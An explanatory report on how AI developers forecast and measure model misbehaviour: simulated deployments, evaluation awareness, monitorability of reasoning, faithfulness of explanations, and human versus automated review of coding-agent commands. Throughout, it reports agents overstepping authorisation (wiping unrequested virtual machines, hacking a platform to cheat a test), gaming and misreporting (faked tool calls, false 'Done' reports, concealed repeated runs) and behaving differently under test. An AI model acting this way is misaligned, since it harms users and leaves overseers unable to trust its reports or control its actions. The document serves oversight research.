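GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI named calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. No one had thought to test for this. OpenAI later ran its automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so it could have caught the problem before release. The older conversations in the sample didn't need to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it when writing the new replies.

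This is the best evidence that simulation can reveal problems nobody is looking for, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was a common one. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misconduct that OpenAI knows of in the conversations sampled. The GPT-5.4 forecast also shows that finding a behaviour is easier than estimating its rate. Calculator hacking was already on the list by then, but OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

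### Separating simulation error from changes in what users ask

A forecast can miss because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own users. If r is the rate of a behaviour, then

forecast / actual = (r on GPT-5.2's conversations / r on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (r on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual)

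where every r comes from simulated GPT-5.4 replies. The first bracket measures the effect of changed conversations, since the model and the simulation stay the same. The second measures simulation error, since the conversations come from the same release. The two can cancel. If older conversations double the rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast looks perfect even though both parts are wrong.

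For GPT-5.4, simulation error caused most of the largest misses, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the simulation error arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its simulation software, whereas it can't control what users ask.

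However, the result covers only a modest change in use. The real GPT-5.4 conversations come from 12 to 26 March, when people had had little time to find new uses for the model, and GPT-5.4 was not a radically different product. A release that let ChatGPT make payments for the first time would attract requests that no old conversation contains. Rates also drift after a release, partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions while it is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed from one release to the next.

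### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a forecast of misbehaviour too low, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it always tells the two apart, the forecast is 0.1% but the real rate is 1%. If it takes 5% of both real and simulated conversations to be tests, the rate is 0.955% in both and the forecast is right. A simulation can therefore arouse some suspicion and still give an accurate forecast, provided it does so as often as real use does and in the same kinds of conversation.

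OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. To see whether simulation avoids this problem, Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with simulated ones and with six groups of conventional tests. They showed each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

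| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests (range across groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript labelled an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The labels seem to depend mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

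These results are good evidence that old conversations make more natural tests than invented ones, but weaker evidence that awareness of being tested has no effect on the forecasts. A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works, and the other two measures miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. An average over hundreds of thousands of ordinary chats could also hide a difference in the few conversations where serious misbehaviour is possible.

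### Simulating a coding agent

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat because one run may include hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, servers and what the agent did earlier. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to anticipate. OpenAI instead has a second model write the tool results. If the refund agent looked up the same order as in the original run, this simulator could return the same record, but if the agent tried to pay a different customer, the simulator would have to invent the bank's response.

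Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the tool simulator four aids: the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw the start of each task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

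A simulator can fool a judge and still produce an inaccurate forecast. For example, it might write convincing error messages but seldom include an exposed password, giving the agent too few chances to misuse one. The researchers had also spent eight rounds adjusting the instructions for both the simulator and the judge. In later tests, a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated ending as the real one about 42% of the time, so it could sometimes tell them apart. OpenAI tested accuracy more directly by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, and found that the simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error.

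#### Two later forecasts

OpenAI has since used the method on newer agents. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", so the forecast covers unpredictability as well as harm. In one real case, an employee had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it wiped three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost.

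Monitoring of employees' real use showed a rise similar in size to the forecast. This is the closest thing to a successful check for an agent, but it is weakened because some of the simulated tasks came from employees already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite trend for the next model. On 54,218 matched tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The counts are small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Assuming the two counts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%.

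Evaluation awareness makes this harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The close match between simulated and real use that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for newer agents. OpenAI replies that the original traffic came from a mix of models, so the rates aren't directly comparable, and that leaving out every task where either model voiced awareness still gives 57% fewer flags. This check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks where a model was aware but didn't show it in its written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found voiced awareness in 41% to 51% of its own tests of GPT-6 Astra and concluded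 that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample may contain none of the rarest failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million would contain 0.1 failures on average and have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

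The 3/n rule for trials without a failure comes from the same formula. The upper limit is the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 2.996/n. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a run flagged at severity 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, each model's true rate of such runs could still be as high as one in 18,000. If employees gave the agent 100,000 similar tasks a week, that rate would produce five or six severity 4 runs a week.

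OpenAI puts the lowest rate its study could practically measure at one case in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one such case on average, but 37% of the time it would contain none. Discovering a new kind of behaviour takes a larger sample, since an audit might overlook a single odd reply. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds of misconduct only above a rate of about one in 35,000.

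Grading errors matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. If a grader wrongly flags ten replies in every 100,000, and the true rate falls from two to one per 100,000, the measured rate falls only from 12 to 11. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure after release, the two could agree closely and both be wrong. A close match shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag, but people have to check separately whether the flags are correct.

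Developers can measure rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs in one in ten million conversations, and only in the 1% where an agent can delete files. Within that group the rate is one in 100,000, so a million conversations from it would contain about ten failures. Dividing the measured rate by 100 would recover the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. The approach works only if the developer knows where the failures are concentrated, and reweighting old conversations cannot reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old model didn't have.

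### What outside auditors can do with public conversations

Outside auditors without access to OpenAI's traffic can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to share their chats. OpenAI's researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with those in real use.

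Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts had an average error of 2.44× when based on WildChat and 1.75× when based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given way 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 also appeared in the WildChat test at about its real rate, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct from 2.5× to 3.1×, though this difference could be due to chance.

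Individual forecasts vary widely around these averages. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which included two more models, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor whose forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 should therefore allow for a real rate of about 1 to 110. That is precise enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to enforce a limit of, say, 20 per 100,000.

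WildChat is much worse for forecasting agent behaviour. Errors for six such behaviours, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work is complete, were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An auditor studying the refund agent would need public records of agents at work, and Sheahan and Carroll call for someone to collect them.

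Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.97). They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

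OpenAI holds the traffic, writes the graders' instructions, runs the simulation and decides what to publish, so an outsider can produce a forecast from WildChat but can't find out how accurate it was unless OpenAI releases the real rates. Registering forecasts publicly, as the team did for GPT-5.4, makes it harder to adjust them quietly later, but it doesn't let anyone else inspect the conversations.

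Publishing a forecast doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but wrote in its GPT-5.6 report that it had since changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future. An outside auditor could make this promise easier to enforce by keeping a copy of the grader and its instructions from the day of the forecast, and having OpenAI run that copy on a random sample of traffic after release.

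## Whether an agent's explanations help people predict it

A shop clerk can read the refund agent's reason for refusing a refund, even though she can't simulate a deployment. Researchers have tested how much such reasons help readers predict what a model will do next.

### The counterfactual simulation test

Suppose the agent refuses to refund a coat that a customer bought 40 days ago and paid for in euros. It explains that the shop accepts returns only within 30 days. A tester changes the purchase date to 10 days ago and asks the clerk what the agent will do now. She predicts a refund, based on the explanation. The tester gives the agent the changed order, known as a counterfactual, and it refuses again. The explanation misled her, perhaps because the agent was actually responding to the payment in euros.

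*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) sets out this test for language models, building on older research into whether people can mentally simulate a model. A reader sees an input x, the model's output o and its explanation e, and forms a picture h of how the model works. The reader then predicts the model's output for a new input x′. This prediction, h(x′), can be "can't tell". A good explanation is general, meaning that the reader can use it to predict outputs for other inputs, and precise, meaning that those predictions are correct. "Order 4417 is not eligible" isn't general, because it doesn't help the clerk predict the output for any other order. The explanation about 30 days is general but, in this example, imprecise.

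High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped. If the agent refuses nine requests in ten, a clerk who always predicts a refusal is right 90% of the time without reading anything. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their score is the share of the remaining gap that the explanation closes:

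gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises correct predictions from 60% to 75%, the gain is 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means no improvement, and a negative gain means the explanation misled readers more often than it helped them. An improvement from 96% to 97.5% is also a 37.5% gain, though it corrects only 1.5 predictions in 100 instead of 15, so a tester should report the raw accuracies too. Because the gain is a net figure, a rise from 60 correct predictions to 75 could mean the explanation corrected 15 wrong predictions and changed no others, or that it corrected 25 and made 10 correct ones wrong.

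Randomness in an agent's failures limits the gain from its explanations. An observer who knows only that Agents A and B each succeed 80% of the time will always predict success and be right 80% of the time. A fails exactly when a task involves foreign currency, so if it explains this, the observer can predict all its failures and the gain is 100%. B fails at random, so even an honest explanation can't help the observer and the gain is zero.

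### How much self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions from seven datasets and explained its answers. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, or which group of pedestrians a car should hit. For the counterfactuals, the researchers chose cases from the same datasets that differed from the original in at most two features. They used existing cases because random edits can produce medically implausible patients, and they limited the differences because larger changes can make the test depend on facts the explanation doesn't contain. Five other language models then predicted the tested models' answers to 7,000 such counterfactuals.

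Every model's explanations helped, raising correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and closing 11% to 36.5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. If the same model had both of the highest figures, its explanations raised accuracy from about 70% to about 81%. The share of the gap closed varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

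Randomness explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to find out how well someone could do by always predicting each model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that strategy would have given a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The wider data don't suggest that misleading explanations mostly hide social biases. When models predicted people's incomes, changing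 the person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age made no difference.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations contain information about the model that an outsider's don't. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations gave a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The difference is small, though. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, and across the families an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the value therefore seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. Either kind of explanation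 helps a clerk who only wants to predict the agent, but an auditor can't treat a gain of 36% as proof that the explanation describes what happened inside the model.

The predictors in this study were language models, so it doesn't show how much people would gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and models as predictors, with the same two phases, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Both studies concern answers to questions. To test the refund agent, a shop would have to run it several times on each changed order, in a copy of the real system. Clerks would then predict whether the agent would pay, refuse or ask for help.

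### Convincing, faithful and monitorable explanations

Other measures of explanations ask different questions, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people how convincing they find it, but this mostly measures style. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which assertive wording made answers seem more factual without making them so, and another in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Automated judges have a similar weakness. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained to imitate the results of tool calls and learned to add assurances of success, which raised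 its scores from an AI judge but not its accuracy.

A faithfulness test checks whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a cue known to have changed its answer. A tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it. For the refund agent, the cue could be a note that the customer is a friend of the manager.

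This test works only on models that follow the hint, and newer models rarely do. Out of 1,000 questions, a model might switch its answer on 200, which gives the tester 200 explanations to check. If its successor switches on only ten, the tester learns almost nothing about how it explains the other 990 answers. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

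Monitorability concerns whether someone can detect a given behaviour by reading a model's reasoning or watching its actions. A second model, called a monitor, often does this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines monitorability as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". To measure it, a tester could collect 100 runs in which the refund agent broke a rule and 100 in which it didn't, then count how many of each the monitor flags. A monitor can do well on this test without explaining why the agent broke the rule or predicting whether it will do so again.

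*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, found that several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. They warned that the scores apply to default behaviour and can't replace tests against a model trying to evade its monitor. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra covers ordinary and adversarial conditions, including attempts to evade the monitor.

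More recent results are less encouraging. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how far they can control what they write. Both matter because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and a model that can control its reasoning could leave out the incriminating part. Base models that predict text more accurately can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two measures imperfect proxies but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor.

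On 2 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. These findings are consistent with the high scores from 2025, because a model is most likely to write out its reasoning on problems it can't solve otherwise, and as models improve, fewer tasks are that hard.

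The four measures can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose the refund agent refuses to refund any order paid for in a foreign currency, and this time it also skipped reading the refund policy. The table compares four explanations it might write.

| What the agent writes | Convincing? | Mentions the currency? | Helps predict the next refusal? | Reveals the skipped policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
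| "I have carefully checked your order against our terms, and it is not eligible." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "I considered the date, the item and the currency." | Probably | Yes | Hardly | No |
| "I refuse all orders paid in a foreign currency." | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I didn't open the policy, so I refused to be safe." | No | No | Hardly | Yes |

The second answer passes a faithfulness test because it names the cue, but doesn't show how much the currency mattered. The third is the most useful to a clerk, while a supervisor looking for broken rules needs the fourth. If a developer trains the agent on customers' ratings, it may well learn to write answers like the first.

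### Checking an agent's report against its log

If the scaffold logs an agent's actions, evaluators can check the agent's claims about them, though they have no similar record of its reasons. Report accuracy is the share of an agent's claims about its actions that the log confirms.

Suppose the refund agent reports that it looked up the order, read the policy, paid £20 and emailed the customer, and that she now has the money. The log shows the lookup, the payment and the email, and it shows that the agent never opened the policy. It doesn't show whether the money arrived. Three of the four claims that can be checked against the log are true, so report accuracy is 75%. If the tester counts the uncheckable claim as a failure, accuracy is 60%.

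Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The scores they published for an automated detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims were false or unsupported, so the records supported about 79% of claims. The reports had about six claims each. If every claim were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, only about a quarter of reports would be free of errors, but 63% were. This suggests that errors cluster in some reports, though differences in length may explain part of the gap.

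The developers had all chosen to log their sessions and worked on public code, so the rate may differ inside companies. Checking can be partly automated. The detector, built on GPT-6 Astra with a list of common kinds of false claim, caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when the researchers asked the same model to find them without the list. About 9% of the detector's alarms were false.

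#### Claims about results

Many misleading reports describe the agent's actions correctly but overstate the results. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated the success of the work, and only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfinished. The 4% figure may be too low, because users probably notice a broken result more readily than a misreported action. Even so, a tester who checks only claims about actions is likely to miss most misleading claims.

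Claims about results are harder to check because the log may not show whether they are true. For example, the only way to check the Replit agent's claim that its deletion was irreversible was to try the rollback.

#### What a report leaves out

An agent can also score 100% by claiming very little. OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, addresses this by checking for omissions as well as false claims. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Software counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. An AI judge then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had read.

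| Reviews that missed at least one file | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 53% | 28% | 20% |

When both false claims and omissions are counted, 76% of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% of Claude Opus 5's. Grok-4.6 looks far more honest than Opus 5 if only false claims are counted.

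Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users at least knew to look further. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to delegate part of the work to other agents led them to open more files, but for every model, at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. The researchers designed the five tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday requests.

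A write-up can mislead without containing any false statement. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a new training method for language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither came close to the benchmark, a recent method developed by humans. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten repeats will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average.

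The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out. Both write-ups also presented mechanisms that had little effect as important, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

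A claim-by-claim score would miss most of this. A tester could catch it by listing in advance the facts a reader needs, such as the number of training runs and the source of the method, and counting how many the report includes.

### Why a complete log is not an explanation

If reports are unreliable, a company might give its staff the full log instead. A log is better evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different order. When the agent refuses a refund on a coat bought 40 days ago in euros, its log contains both the date and the currency, but the clerk can't tell which one led to the refusal. Bellot and colleagues' two medical agents could likewise produce identical logs for years before making different choices. A large set of logs can reveal patterns, but the clerk has to work out the explanation herself.

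Logs can also be misread or falsified. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had finished, and a later check found an error. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log is therefore reliable evidence only if software outside the agent's control records it.

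Most people won't read a long log anyway. They use the agent's explanation to decide what to check, so a persuasive explanation can let more errors through even if it contains useful information. Suppose the agent gets a share e of refunds wrong, the clerk checks a share c of all refunds, and she spots an error with probability d when she checks. The share of refunds that are wrong and go through is

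e(1 − cd)

With e = 20%, c = 50% and d = 80%, this share is 12%. Suppose the agent adds a fluent explanation to every refund. The explanations help her spot 90% of the errors in the refunds she checks, but they also reassure her, so she checks only 20% of refunds. The share rises to 16.4% because the drop in checking outweighs the improvement in each check.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents put the evidence next to each claim and list what they haven't verified. For example, an agent that had tested a plugin only with a mock client would report that result and say it had not checked whether the plugin starts in the real application. A reader could then check the doubtful claims first. Researchers have yet to test whether such reports lead people to make better decisions.

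## How well people supervise a coding agent

The number of bad refunds that get past the clerk depends largely on how often she spots an error when she checks. Anthropic has measured a similar rate for people supervising Claude Code, its coding agent. In an experiment published in August 2026 to test whether people notice a bad action, most participants approved a clearly dangerous command. Six months earlier, the company had published records of how often Claude Code's users approve, interrupt and redirect it in everyday work. Those records show how often users step in, but not whether they needed to.

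### From permission prompts to automated review

Until recently, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting problem approval fatigue, meaning that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of using an agent to save time.

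Many users avoid permission prompts, which leaves the agent's actions unreviewed unless the review is automated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

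Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Some low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. For shell commands and other riskier actions, the second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the second model to approve an action. This is a sensible precaution because assertive wording easily sways both people and AI judges. A quick first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, answers yes or no, and a slower second stage reconsiders any action the first one flags.

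When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

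### The permission experiment

To justify the change of default, Anthropic compared the automated check with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the automated check on the same commands.

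The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the check and six were refused only by the testers. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
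| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people were a poor backup for the check, catching six (about 5%) of the 116 commands it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

The table also shows that the number of commands stopped depends heavily on how a company combines the person and the check. If either could block a command, they would stop 943, only six more than the check alone. If the check instead passed suspicious commands to the person for a final decision, they might stop as few as 137, because testers approved 800 of the commands that the check would have blocked. A warning would presumably make people look more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that. Whether it does matters for auto mode's fallback, which returns control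 to the user in the sessions where the check has objected most often.

#### Detection over a session

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length.

Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so this fall comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people over time. It looks like approval fatigue, but testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the quickest and least careful from the start. Random timing would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared.

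Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. These explanations call for different remedies, since shorter sessions would help tired reviewers but not people who can't tell what a command does.

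### The missing false-alarm rate

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer refuses. A reviewer who refused every action would detect every dangerous command but make the agent useless. Even deciding by coin toss would detect about half of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts or how often the check would have blocked them.

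Claude Code's real users provide a rough baseline: they reject about 3% of permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused ordinary commands at the same rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. That would mean they were not clicking entirely at random, though they still approved most of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's engineering post reports that the check had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of those actions. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more bad actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial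 attempts to leak data, the full check missed 5.7%.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. If the check catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, it stops 89 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so fewer than one in five blocks is justified. That is tolerable when the agent only has to retry after a mistaken block. It would be less tolerable if each block interrupted a person, who would soon learn that most alarms are false.

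People with the testers' detection rate and the users' rejection rate would catch about 14 of the 100 dangerous actions and refuse about 3,000 harmless ones. Not all of those refusals would be errors, because users also reject commands that are safe but unhelpful. This comparison combines results from different people and different versions of the check, so it shows only the rough scale. Even so, the check's advantage is too large for slightly stricter blocking to explain.

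### How far the result applies to real users

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who sees a command that would delete her own work has more reason to read it than someone paid to complete an exercise. But she may also read less carefully if she has approved thousands of prompts over the past year without any trouble. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, so 13.6% is a doubtful estimate of how often real users would refuse such a command.

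Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two of them might account for nearly all of the check's 116 misses, and the check could score quite differently on a new set. Anthropic has published unusually specific numbers, but it chose the commands and the comparison, and it sells the product. Agents that stop less often can do more work, and Anthropic reports in the same announcement that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

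Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds the central result believable because nobody can stay alert while clicking "OK" every few steps. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he would like more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and in its engineering post it describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes.

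#### An experiment in which people did better

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

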